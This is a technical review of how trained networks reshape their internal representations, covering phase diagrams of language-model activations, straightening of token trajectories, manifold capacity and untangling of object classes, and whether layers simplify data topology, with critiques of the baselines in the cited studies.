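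How much of its random geometry a network keeps after training depends on the scale of its initial weights. When Brandon and colleagues started with small weights, the network learned a low-dimensional representation and gave correct answers in a region of the surface left out of training. When they started with large weights, the representation stayed high-dimensional and the network failed in that region. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) reports a similar contrast in tanh networks. Those with small initial weights began with almost flat geometry and then pushed points towards the centres of their classes, while those with large weights kept most of their random geometry. The theory of random networks may therefore describe some trained networks quite well, but these networks have learned little about the structure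 of the task.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 8 trained large language models with 156 untrained versions, made by replacing the weights inside the transformer blocks with random numbers. It describes each document's activations at each layer by two quantities. The *document dimension* is the participation ratio of the activations within the document. The *document distinguishability* is the squared distance between the document's average activation and that of other documents, divided by a measure of the spread within the document.

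With small random weights, most untrained versions drifted towards high distinguishability and low dimension, which corresponds to tokens within a document collapsing together. With large random weights, most drifted the other way, with documents spread over many dimensions and hard to tell apart. All eight trained models settled near a distinguishability of 1.08 and a dimension of 117, although their activation spaces have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

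Song and colleagues call the region around this point the "working phase". They drew its boundary using the later layers of the same eight models, so finding those models inside it is not an independent test. Their analysis of motion near the central point is more informative. Differences between trajectories shrank by about 1.1% per layer in trained models and grew by about 2.2% in untrained ones. These effects are small. If they held for 40 layers, differences would shrink by about a third in trained models and grow to about 2.4 times their size in untrained ones. The analysis also covers only the two summary quantities, so a trained model could still separate individual tokens in other directions.

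Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public snapshots from throughout its training, is a better test because it was not one of the eight. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of its later-layer states in the working region rose from almost none to the vast majority. Over the same interval, each layer's movement stopped depending on the previous layer's movement, as in the eight trained models. But the states were also in the working region at step 0, before any training, so position in the diagram does not by itself distinguish a trained network from a random one.

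## Whether successive states of a text or video follow a straight path

At each layer of a language model, the activations for a sentence's successive tokens form a path. Several studies report that training makes this path turn less sharply in the middle layers, and some researchers think the straighter path helps the model predict the next word.

### Turning angles and their baselines

Let $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ be the activations of successive tokens at one layer, and let $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ be the step from one to the next. The path turns by the angle between successive steps:

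$$c_k = \arccos\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{|v_k|\,|v_{k+1}|}$$

*Trajectory curvature* is the average of these angles over a sentence, and *straightening* is how much this average falls from the first layer to a given later layer. An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, and 180 degrees means it reverses direction.

Unlike the curvature of a smooth curve, this angle stays the same if every activation doubles, and it depends on how far apart the points are. For example, points placed every 10 degrees around a circle give turns of 10 degrees, but placing them every 60 degrees gives turns of 60 degrees.

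One random baseline is a path through points drawn independently from the same distribution, which turns by 120 degrees on average. Any three successive points form a triangle whose angles add up to 180 degrees, so by symmetry the angle at the middle point averages 60 degrees, and the path turns by 180 degrees minus that angle. The average is the same in any number of dimensions, and if the points vary in many directions, almost every turn is close to 120 degrees.

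In a random walk, each step is independent of the last and as likely to go one way as the opposite way, so the average turn is 90 degrees. Only an average below 90 degrees shows that the path tends to keep going in the same direction.

The proposed benefit of a straight path is that the next activation can be predicted by *linear extrapolation*, which means continuing the path in a straight line. The simplest version repeats the last step. If all steps have length 1, its error is √(2 − 2 cos c), where c is the angle between the last step and the next one.

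| Turn | Example of such a path | Error from repeating the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Steady movement in one direction | 0 |
| 60° | Corners of a regular hexagon | 1 |
| 90° | Random walk in many dimensions | 1.41 |
| 120° | Independent points in many dimensions | 1.73 |

Predicting no movement at all gives an error of 1, so repeating the last step helps only if the turns are below 60 degrees.

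### From videos to sentences

The idea comes from research on vision. Suppose a single bright pixel moves one place to the right in each frame of a video. If we treat each frame as a list of pixel values, any two frames are equally far apart, so three successive frames form an equilateral triangle and the path turns by 120 degrees. Repeating the last step then predicts a pixel of double brightness in its current place and negative brightness in its previous one. If a system instead represents the pixel by its position, the path is straight and repeating the last step predicts the next position correctly.

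As Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) recount in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hénaff, Goris and Simoncelli proposed in 2019 that the human visual system straightens natural videos in a similar way. Their experiments on human perception supported the idea, as did later recordings from early visual areas in macaques. AlexNet, an early network trained to classify images, did not straighten videos, and Hénaff and colleagues suggested that straightening might arise only in systems that learn to predict.

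Language models do learn to predict, so Hosseini and Fedorenko applied the same measure to 8,408 sentences in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The average turn fell by roughly 10 degrees between the first layer and the middle layers, and for some sentences it rose again towards the last layer. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change.

Curvature fell more in larger models, across five sizes from 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The fall also depended on the amount of training text. A 12-layer model trained on 1 million words barely straightened the paths of sentences. Straightening increased with 10 million words and again with 100 million, but 1 billion words produced no further increase.

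In another experiment, GPT-2 XL received the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and continued each one by always choosing the most likely next token. From about layer 7, these continuations had straighter paths than the original human-written sentences. Hosseini and Fedorenko call this comparison perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis. But text written this way tends to be repetitive, as in their example "very good player, he is a", so the text itself, rather than extrapolation by the model, could explain the difference. Sentences with more predictable words also had straighter paths in the middle layers, although the correlation was at most about 0.2.

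### What a fall of ten degrees means

In Hosseini and Fedorenko's plots, sentences turn by an average of roughly 110 to 130 degrees in layer 1 and 100 to 120 degrees in layer 20. The layer 1 range includes the baseline for independent points, and the layer 20 range is still above the baseline for a random walk. At a turn of 110 degrees, predicting that the last step will repeat gives an error of 1.64 step lengths. The best prediction from the last step alone is a move back by about a third of a step.

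A path can straighten within this range without gaining any overall direction. Suppose each activation's deviation from the average activation is ρ times the previous token's deviation plus an independent random part. If the overall spread stays constant and the activations vary in many directions, the typical turn satisfies

$$\cos c = -\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

This gives 120 degrees for ρ = 0 and about 110 degrees for ρ = 0.3, approaching 90 degrees as ρ approaches 1. As ρ rises, successive activations become more alike, but they never move steadily in one direction. Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge a similar explanation, in which prediction favours slowly changing information about the context and straighter paths are a side effect.

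Variation between tokens could also hide a steady drift. If the activations drifted at each step by about half the typical size of the independent variation around that drift, the average turn would still be about 110 degrees. Steps several tokens apart would then tend to point the same way, so comparing them can help show whether there is a drift.

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) includes such a comparison as part of a study of reading times. For each word, Barenholtz fitted a straight line to the activations of the previous three words, then calculated the absolute value of the cosine between that line and each later step. In layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, this value was 0.44 for the step to the current word, and 0.10, 0.08 and 0.08 for the three steps after that.

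Barenholtz compares these values with 0.029, the average for random vectors in 768 dimensions, and interprets the 0.44 as local continuity. But the fitted line and the step to the current word share an activation, so they are not independent. Independent random activations would give 0.5, because their paths tend to turn back and taking the absolute value removes the sign. With ρ = 0.2, the model above gives 0.44 and then 0.09, very close to the measurements, even though its path turns by 114 degrees on average and has no persistent direction. The last two measurements are higher than this model predicts, but random steps that vary mainly in about 100 directions would also give 0.08.

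In the final layer, the alignment stayed at 0.54 for all three later steps. This does not show steady movement either, because a path going back and forth along one dominant direction would also have a high absolute cosine.

Barenholtz also found a correlation of only 0.044 between how surprising a word was and how far its activation lay from the extrapolated point. If GPT-2 predicted words by extending this path, the activations of surprising words should usually lie further from that point.

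### Straightening with more context

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from Google. They used 600 sequences from a collection of stories whose last word is predictable only from the wider context. Straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25, then declined. It was much weaker when they shuffled the tokens, so straightening depends on word order as well as on which words appear.

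They then tested whether paths become straighter as the model learns a pattern from its context. They assigned 36 unrelated words to the squares of a 6-by-6 grid and gave the model the words visited on a random walk of up to 1,024 tokens. Late in the walk, the model gave higher scores to words on neighbouring squares than to other words. The paths for new five-word walks were also straighter late in the context than early on, by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

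In a harder version, each square of a hidden 4-by-4 grid could produce any of four related words. The paths again became straighter with more context, even for pairs of words that came from neighbouring squares but had never appeared next to each other.

These results show that straightening can accompany learning, but a random walk has no direction to extrapolate. If each step went to a randomly chosen neighbouring square and the activations for the 36 words were all equally far apart, the average turn would be 138 degrees, because 30% of steps return to the word before last. If the activations instead formed a flat map of the grid, the average would be 97 degrees. The path would be much straighter, but the last step would still barely help to predict the next. Straightening in this task may therefore mean that the model has learned which words are neighbours.

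Across five context lengths, average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores for neighbouring words. Both rose as the context grew, so the five averages could easily correlate this strongly without one causing the other. Hosseini and colleagues also report *Menger curvature*, the inverse radius of the circle through three points, as a complementary measure, but it adds no information to the turning angle c, because they first rescale every step to length 1, which makes it equal to 2 sin(c/2). The participation ratio is a more useful addition, and it fell with longer context.

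Question-and-answer tasks gave different results. When the model saw repeated examples of countries and their capitals, the fixed text between question and answer became straighter with each example. The questions became less straight after the first example, and the answers did not change significantly, although the analysis included only cases the model got right. In multiple-choice riddles, the list of options became straighter after eight examples, while the answers became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for different tasks. The results show at least that a model can answer correctly without the path through the answer becoming straighter.

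### Does straightness affect predictions?

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether turns in the path are related to the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two tokens. For each token in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, they averaged the last three turns. Sharper turns went with higher entropy, most clearly in the middle layers, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the turns explain about 2% of the variation in entropy.

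To test for a causal effect, King and colleagues added a vector to one activation in a middle layer and continued the computation. The vector was a fifth as long as the step to the next token. Changes in the path's curvature were reliably related to changes in entropy only when the vector lay in directions along which the path had been moving. The relationship was strongest for vectors in the plane of the last two steps. There was no reliable relationship for vectors in random directions or in the directions in which activations vary most overall.

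Random vectors barely change the angle of the latest turn, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. In GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, the part of a random vector that lies in the plane typically changes this angle by about 0.3 degrees, while a vector entirely in the plane can change it by up to about 11 degrees. Most of the random vector moves the activation in other directions, and the effects of that movement on entropy could hide any effect of the turn. King and colleagues reweighted the data to match the sizes of the curvature changes, but this does not remove the movement in other directions.

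Vectors in the plane change the activation's position as well as the angle. The experiment therefore shows that movement along these directions affects entropy, but it does not isolate the effect of curvature. A useful control would lengthen the latest step along its own direction, which moves the activation without changing the latest turn.

King and colleagues also trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens. An extra loss at layers 7 and 8 penalized curvature in some models and rewarded it in others. Compared with ordinary models, those trained for straighter paths had slightly lower entropy on all three test sets, and those trained for more curved paths had slightly higher entropy on two of the three. The comparison covered only sentences whose curvature had changed as intended in both kinds of model, so the effect on all text could be smaller.

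This is better causal evidence because the researchers changed the training objective directly, though the extra loss could have altered other properties of the activations too. It also counts against the idea that straight paths improve prediction, because all the models, including those with tangled paths, predicted held-out text about equally well. The straighter ones were more confident but not more accurate. The changes in curvature may have been too small to matter. Penalties at other layers did make predictions worse.

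### Straightness as a training objective

Some researchers now use straightness as a goal when training models to plan. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) applies it to a *world model*, a network that predicts how its representation of the surroundings will change after an action. The training loss adds a penalty for turns to the usual prediction error:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} - \lambda\,\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{|v_t|\,|v_{t+1}|}$$

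Here the steps v connect the representations of successive observations, and λ controls the strength of the penalty.

The penalty does not depend on the length of the steps, so the network could still shrink all its representations almost to a point, where prediction is trivial. The paper therefore presents the penalty as compatible with separate methods that prevent this collapse. The penalty also ignores changes in speed, which can make even a perfectly straight path hard to extrapolate.

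Huang, LeCun and Balestriero introduced a similar objective for language models, *Semantic Tube Prediction*, in 2026. According to King and colleagues, it encourages the path across tokens to be locally straight and lets models learn more from the same amount of data. Such a result could show that straight paths are useful when training encourages them, but it would not show that ordinary language models predict by extrapolation.

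### One token's path through the layers

The path across tokens describes how the representations of successive tokens differ at one layer. A different path follows a single token from layer to layer. Each step is the update that a layer adds to the residual stream, so the path's shape describes how the model processes that token.

*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) measured this path in 12 text-encoding models, using one word from each of 100 sentences. It compared the path's turns with those of artificial paths with the same step lengths but random directions. In high dimensions, almost all the random turns are close to 90 degrees. It also divided the path's length by the straight-line distance between its ends. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and about √N for N perpendicular steps of equal length.

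In the 12-layer version of BERT, an early language model, only 45 of 1,100 turns differed from 90 degrees by more than 10 degrees. The length ratio was 5.29, compared with 3.42 for the random paths. The ends were therefore closer together than they would be if the updates were independent, which suggests that some later layers partly undo earlier updates. In the 24-layer version, the ratio was 10.07, compared with 4.72 for the random paths.

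Di Sipio and colleagues interpret these bends as evidence that the tokens move through a curved space, by analogy with general relativity, although they acknowledge that their measures are indirect. Paths can also bend in a flat space if each layer moves the token in a different direction. The updates are clearly not random, but random directions are a weak baseline, since any consistent relationship between two layers' updates will produce unusual angles. Untrained networks would be a more informative control.

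They also found that removing "river" from a sentence changed the path of "bank" more than removing "yesterday" from the end. Context affects the path, but removing "river" here also moves "bank" to an earlier position, while removing "yesterday" does not.

### Straight paths and flat surfaces

A straight path can lie on a curved surface. For example, the saddle y = (x₁² − x₂²)/2 contains the straight line x₁ = x₂, where the height y is zero. Researchers who measured only the turns along that line could not tell how the surface bends in other directions. A path can also be crooked on a flat surface, like a random walk on a sheet of paper. To infer a surface's shape, researchers would need many paths that cross the same region in different directions.

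A straight path does not imply a low dimension. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) measured the paths of Qwen3-4B's activations across tokens and through layers as it processed English stories. At the last word of a sentence, both paths became straighter, while the estimated local intrinsic dimension peaked. This is possible because straightness describes one sequence of activations, while dimension describes how all the activations near a point are spread.

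## How easily the sets of activations for different classes can be separated

An image classifier usually ends in a linear layer, which can separate two classes only if a flat boundary runs between their activations. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) argued that the primate visual system has to solve a similar problem. The eye sends the brain a pattern of activity in about a million cells. As a face turns or moves closer, this pattern traces a curved surface with only a few dimensions, called the face's object manifold. Even if the surfaces for two faces don't cross, they can be folded around each other like two crumpled sheets of paper, so that no flat boundary separates them.

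According to their *untangling hypothesis*, successive stages of visual processing rearrange these surfaces until a plane can separate them. The information needed to identify a face is present from the start, but a single neuron can extract it by comparing a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold only after the surfaces are untangled. In a demonstration with two computer-modelled faces, mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting were enough to tangle the raw images.

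The hypothesis only requires the surfaces to become separable, so they can remain curved. To test it, researchers need a measure of separability that they can compare across layers and networks.

### How many classes fit

*Manifold capacity* measures how easily a plane can separate the sets of activations for different classes. Each of P classes is randomly labelled + or −, so dogs and teapots might be + while cats and trains are −. A plane through the origin separates this labelling if every activation from the + classes lies on one side and every activation from the − classes lies on the other. For a layer with N neurons, where N is the ambient dimension, the capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a plane can separate most random labellings.

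The simplest case is a class whose inputs all produce the same activation, so that it is a single point. For P points in general position, a formula due to Thomas Cover gives the number of labellings that a plane can separate:

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

A line through the origin can separate 8 of the 16 possible labellings of four points in two dimensions. The separable fraction is always exactly half when there are twice as many points as neurons, and in large layers it falls abruptly around that value. With 100 neurons, a plane can separate more than 99.99% of the labellings of 150 points, but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 250. The capacity is therefore 2 points per neuron.

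At the other extreme, suppose each class fills an infinite flat D-dimensional space. A plane can keep such a class on one side only if it runs parallel to it, which uses up D of the plane's N degrees of freedom. With P classes, N − PD degrees of freedom remain, and the classes can be treated as P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D), or 0.049 for D = 20. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) shows that classes of any shape that spans D dimensions have a capacity between these two limits.

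### Balls

Now let each class be a D-dimensional ball with its centre at distance 1 from the origin and a radius of R. The balls have random positions and orientations. To keep a ball on one side, the plane has to clear its nearest point as well as its centre. In units where the centre of a ball is typically at distance 1 from a random plane, the ball extends about R√D towards the plane, because each of its D dimensions gives it another direction in which to stick out. For D of about 5 or more, the capacity is approximately

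$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ \kappa - z)^2\right], \qquad \kappa = \frac{R\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}$$

where α is the capacity and z is a standard Gaussian variable. If R is 0, this gives the capacity of points, 2. For D = 20, κ is 3.16 when R = 1 and 2 when R = 0.5.

| Shape of each class | Capacity | Classes that fit in 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Single point | 2 | 8,192 |
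| 20-dimensional ball, R = 0.5 | 0.200 | 820 |
| 20-dimensional ball, R = 1 | 0.091 | 372 |
| Infinite flat 20-dimensional space | 0.049 | 200 |

When R√D is large, the formula simplifies to (1 + 1/R²)/D. For the ball with R = 1, this gives 0.10, which is close to the full formula's value. For the ball with R = 0.5, it gives 0.25, which is a quarter too high because R√D is only 2.2.

A small radius R can make up for a high dimension D. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) notes that capacity stays the same as long as R√D does. This is only approximately true, but the approximation is good for small balls. For example, a radius of 0.1 in 100 dimensions gives a capacity of 0.52, and a radius of 0.2 in 25 dimensions gives 0.53.

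### Anchor points and general shapes

Real classes are not balls, so Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky looked for the ball equivalent to a given shape. They used the plane that separates the classes with the widest margin. The direction perpendicular to this plane is a weighted sum of at most one point from each class. They call this point the class's *anchor point*. It can lie on the class or in the space the class encloses. It moves when the positions or labels of the other classes change, so each class has a distribution of anchor points.

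Two averages over this distribution describe the class. The *manifold radius* is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor points from the class's centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The *manifold dimension* is

$$D_M = \mathbb{E}\left[(t \cdot \hat{s})^2\right]$$

where t is a random Gaussian vector that represents the influence of all the other classes, and ŝ is the unit vector from the centre to the anchor point. In a ball, the anchor point always lies directly opposite t, so $D_M$ equals the average squared length of t, which is D. In other shapes the two line up less well, and $D_M$ is smaller. Putting the manifold radius and dimension into the ball formula gives a good estimate of the capacity when $D_M$ is about 5 or more.

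The manifold dimension differs from both the intrinsic dimension and the linear dimension. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid with ten radii of length r and 190 of length 0.1r. Its intrinsic dimension is 200. Its manifold dimension is about 14 when r is small but approaches 200 as r grows, because the shorter radii have little effect on the choice of separating plane only while they are small compared with the distance to the centre.

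The earlier closed curve with 100 frequencies is a more extreme case, with an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 200. Chung and colleagues found that small curves of this type have a manifold dimension of roughly 2 log D, where D is the number of dimensions the curve spans. The manifold dimension of this curve is therefore about 11 if the curve is small, but close to 200 if it is large.

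Separability also depends on where the classes lie relative to each other. *Centre correlation* is the average absolute cosine between the centres of different classes. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to centres that share a few common directions. These directions do not help to separate random labellings, so only the remaining part of each centre counts. If half of every centre's squared length comes from one shared vector, the useful part is 0.71 times the centre's length. A ball with R = 0.5 then acts like one with R = 0.71, and for D = 20 the capacity falls from 0.200 to 0.130.

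### Image networks

Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, found that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changes object manifolds in a way that increases capacity. Cohen and colleagues then studied three other classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, in much more detail. Most of their classes came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 50 classes at a time and sampled 4,096 neurons from each layer.

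One set of measurements used the tenth of each class's images that AlexNet recognised most confidently, around 100 per class. Between AlexNet's input and its last feature layer, the manifold dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. By the ball formula, these changes raise the capacity from about 0.019 to 0.11. The fall in dimension alone would raise it to 0.07, and the fall in radius alone to 0.03. Cohen and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement to dimension, based on their own calculations.

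Capacity rose modestly through most of the network and then considerably in the last stages, while dimension increased in some middle layers before it fell. Single operations often reduced some geometric measures and increased others. ReLU usually reduced radii and centre correlations but increased dimension. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, reduced radii and dimension but usually increased correlations. Sequences of convolution, ReLU and pooling consistently reduced correlations and tended to reduce radius and dimension.

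The team ran two controls. A network with the same architecture but random weights hardly improved capacity. When the team shuffled the images among the classes, capacity stayed the same in every layer, close to that of the real classes at the input.

Cohen and colleagues also measured capacity without the theory, by a simulation:

1. Project all the activations onto n random directions.
2. Label the classes at random many times, and record how often a plane can separate them.
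3. Find the n at which this happens half the time. The capacity is P divided by that n.

For example, if 50 classes reach the halfway point at n = 500, their capacity is 0.1. The simulated values agreed well with the theoretical ones, even though the theory assumes very large numbers of neurons and classes.

In a further experiment, each "class" consisted of versions of a single image that the team had shifted or sheared by small amounts, which form a smooth surface with one or two intrinsic dimensions. Capacity rose here too, and for the strongest distortions it was almost 100 times higher in the last layer than at the input. This experiment is the closest in the study to DiCarlo and Cox's hypothesis, because its object manifolds are surfaces rather than sets of separate photographs.

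### Speech and language

Different people pronounce the same word differently, so a spoken word has an object manifold too. In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to identify words and measured the manifolds of 50 words, each spoken by 50 people. The capacity for words increased in later layers, while the radius, dimension and centre correlation decreased. When they trained the same architecture to identify the speaker instead, the capacity for words did not increase. Untangling therefore depends on the training task and does not follow from the sounds or the architecture alone.

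Classes can become more separable even when a network is trained without labels for them. The team also trained Deep Speech 2, which transcribes speech letter by letter and isn't given words as categories. Words, phonemes and parts of speech still became more separable in its later layers, though the gain for words was smaller than in the network trained with word labels.

Applications of capacity to large language models are recent. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) uses capacity to study how prompts adapt a model to a task. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures capacity over time instead of over layers, to track how the sets of activations for different concepts change while a model reasons.

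### Capacity as a measure of learning

Researchers distinguish two ways a network can learn a task. In *lazy* learning its internal features barely change and it mostly learns how to use them, whereas in *rich* learning it develops new features for the task. Test accuracy can rise in both cases. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) used a scaling factor to shift training gradually between lazy and rich, and measured the capacity of classes in the last layer on test data. They tested two-layer networks with artificial data and two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Capacity increased more when learning was richer, and they report that it tracked the amount of feature learning better than conventional measures did.

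Radius and dimension can distinguish networks that have the same capacity. One network may reach that capacity by shrinking its classes, and another by reducing the number of directions in which they vary. Chou and colleagues report distinct stages of training and different strategies of this kind, all of which would otherwise be grouped together as "rich" learning.

Their version of the theory also drops the assumption that classes are positioned independently. It calculates the anchor points of all the classes together and adds three measures of alignment: between the centres of different classes, between their directions of variation, and between the centres of some classes and the directions of variation of others. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) had already extended the theory to classes that vary in related ways. Cohen and colleagues had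 found that correlations between the directions of variation had little effect on capacity in AlexNet.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses these measures to look for signs that a trained network will perform poorly on new kinds of data. The theory doesn't guarantee that this will work, because capacity describes whether a plane can separate the activations already collected. Cohen and colleagues only conjectured that a smaller radius and dimension would also help with new examples.

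### Capacity as a training objective

Cohen and colleagues suggest that their measures could guide the training of future networks. Solving for anchor points at every training step would be slow, but a simpler objective can pursue the same goal. Scale every activation to length 1, average the activations in each class, and reward the network for a large sum of singular values of the matrix whose rows are these averages. (The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix multiplied by its transpose.)

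With two classes, the sum is 2 if each class is a single point and the two points are perpendicular. It falls to 1.6 if the classes spread out so that their averages have length 0.8, and to 1.41 if both classes collapse to the same point. Maximising the sum therefore favours both small radii and low correlations between class centres.

Taken to its limit, such training would shrink each class to a single point, leaving no surface to study. A network that must also represent an object's pose or a word's pronunciation could not collapse its classes in this way. DiCarlo and Cox describe an alternative in which object manifolds keep their extent but are arranged so that one projection separates the objects and another reveals their pose.

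### Separable but still curved

An increase in capacity is not evidence that classes have become flatter. For example, if each class is spread over the surface of a 20-dimensional ball with R = 1, moving the class centres twice as far from the origin reduces R to 0.5 and raises the capacity from 0.091 to 0.200. The classes keep the same shape, so their curvatures and intrinsic dimensions do not change.

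Flattening a class can make it harder to separate. The closed curve with 100 frequencies has a capacity of about 1.2 when its radius is 0.1. Its length is 36.5, so cutting it and pulling it straight produces a line that extends about 18 units on either side of the centre. This lowers the capacity to 0.68, because the separating plane has to run almost parallel to every line.

Capacity also can't establish that a class is a manifold. A class lies entirely on one side of a plane exactly when its *convex hull* does. The convex hull is the smallest set without dents or holes that contains the class. A circle therefore has the same capacity as a filled disc, and adding branches or crossings inside the hull doesn't change the capacity. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the estimated radius and dimension followed the known values for artificial classes of 200 points in 1,000 dimensions, even though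 these classes were Gaussian clouds with no curved surface.

The untangling hypothesis requires only separability, so none of this counts against it. The jump in curvature that Kaufman and Azencot found at the output of image classifiers is therefore compatible with the rise in capacity that Cohen and colleagues found in the last stages.

A more practical difficulty is that the manifold dimension depends on the number of samples. If m samples lie in perpendicular directions at the same small distance from their centre, the anchor point is usually the sample that lies furthest towards the plane, and the manifold dimension is roughly 2 log m, or about 9 for 100 samples and 14 for 1,000. The dimension grows even faster for classes of completely random points, where Cohen and colleagues calculate that it is about 0.73 times the number of points, with a radius of 1.46. This gives a dimension of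 73 for 100 points, so AlexNet's value of just over 80 at the input mostly reflects how many photographs each class contained.

The fall to 20 can't have the same cause, because the number of photographs was the same in every layer. Cohen and colleagues also compare each capacity with 2/M, the value for M random points per class, and report that capacity rises from about 2/M at the input to roughly ten times that in the last layers. For the shifted and sheared images, they could add samples until the capacity stopped changing. Stephenson and colleagues divide the manifold dimension by the number of samples, which puts data sets of different sizes on a common scale, but the result still depends on the number of samples if the dimension grows only logarithmically with it.

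Critics can also object that no one needs to separate arbitrary groups of classes, such as dogs and teapots from cats and trains. Fifty classes have about 10¹⁵ possible labellings, and an ordinary classifier uses only 50, each separating one class from the rest. If only 1% of the classes are positive and the plane need not pass through the origin, the capacity for points is about 19, instead of 2 when the labels are evenly split. Correlations between class centres can even help with one labelling and hurt with another. For example, clustering all the animals together makes it easier to separate animals from vehicles, but harder to separate a random half of the animals from the other half.

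*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* presents random labellings as a simple way to assess how useful a representation is for classification in general. They make sense when later stages might need any grouping of the classes, as in a brain that has to learn new tasks. For a network with one fixed task, *The Geometry of Prompting* instead chooses at random among the labellings that set one class against the rest. The theory of Chung and colleagues also covers such unequal labellings, and predicts that their capacity advantage disappears for large classes. When fR² is well above 1, where f is the share of positive classes, the capacity is close to 1/D, much as it is for large classes with evenly split labels.

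## Whether layers simplify the topology of data

No plane can separate two classes when one surrounds the other, as a ring surrounds a disc. Some researchers argue that a classifier must therefore simplify the *topology* of its data. Topology means the properties that survive stretching and bending without tearing or gluing. The outline of a square has the same topology as a circle, because either can bend into the other, but a line segment does not, because straightening the circle requires a cut. Stretching changes distance, curvature and reach, so they are not topological.

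### Counting pieces and holes

*Betti numbers* count a shape's pieces and holes. β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ is the number of independent loops that cannot shrink to a point within the shape, and β₂ is the number of enclosed cavities.

| Shape | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere (surface of a ball) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (surface of a ring doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

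Any loop on a sphere can shrink to a point, but a torus has loops that cannot, such as one that runs around the ring or one that passes through the hole.

A sample of activations is a set of separate points, so it has no loops until the points are connected. *Persistent homology* connects every pair of points within a distance ε of each other, fills in every triangle whose corners are all connected, does the same in higher dimensions, and counts the pieces and holes as ε grows. For example, 12 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are separate pieces until ε reaches 0.52, when neighbours connect and form a loop. The loop lasts until ε reaches 1.73, when triangles whose corners are a third of the circle apart fill it in. Researchers usually treat pieces and holes that last over a wide range of ε as real and brief ones as noise.

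### Why an invertible layer cannot remove a hole

A *homeomorphism* is a continuous map that never sends two points to the same place and has a continuous inverse. Homeomorphisms preserve every Betti number. A tanh layer with a square, invertible weight matrix is a homeomorphism, since each of its steps can be undone. If a layer changes the Betti numbers of a closed and bounded set, it must send different points in the set to the same place. ReLU can do this by setting every negative coordinate to 0. A layer with fewer neurons than the previous layer can do it by projecting a circle onto a line segment.

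Mapping different points to the same place can complicate a shape as well as simplify it. For example, bending a segment until its ends meet creates a loop. But a continuous map cannot split one connected piece into two, so β₀, the number of connected pieces, can never rise from one layer to the next.

*Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) considers two concentric circles. No homeomorphism of the plane makes them separable by a line, because one would still surround the other. The map from (x, y) to (|x|, |y|) folds each circle into a quarter circle, and a line can then separate the two arcs. For circles of radius 1 and 2, x + y is at most √2 (about 1.41) on the inner arc and at least 2 on the outer one. These facts are mathematical, but the premise that a classifier needs a simpler topology is weak.

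Adding a dimension also works, and it removes no holes. Suppose a disc of radius 1 sits inside a ring that extends from radius 2 to radius 3. Apply the map

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x,\ y,\ x^2 + y^2)$$

The new coordinate is at most 1 on the disc and at least 4 on the ring, so a horizontal plane at height 2.5 separates them. Dropping the new coordinate reverses the map, so the map is a homeomorphism onto its image and the ring keeps its hole. Classification therefore does not require simpler topology in the hidden layers. The hole must disappear if the network ends by reducing each input to a single score, because a line cannot contain a loop.

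### What happened in trained classifiers

Naitzat and colleagues tested whether networks simplify topology in practice. They built three artificial data sets with known Betti numbers:

| Data set | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Discs | Nine discs | A larger disc with nine holes, which the first class fills |
| Linked rings | Nine solid rings | Nine solid rings, each linked to one from the first class |
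| Nested spheres | Nine spheres | A larger sphere around each, and a ball inside each |

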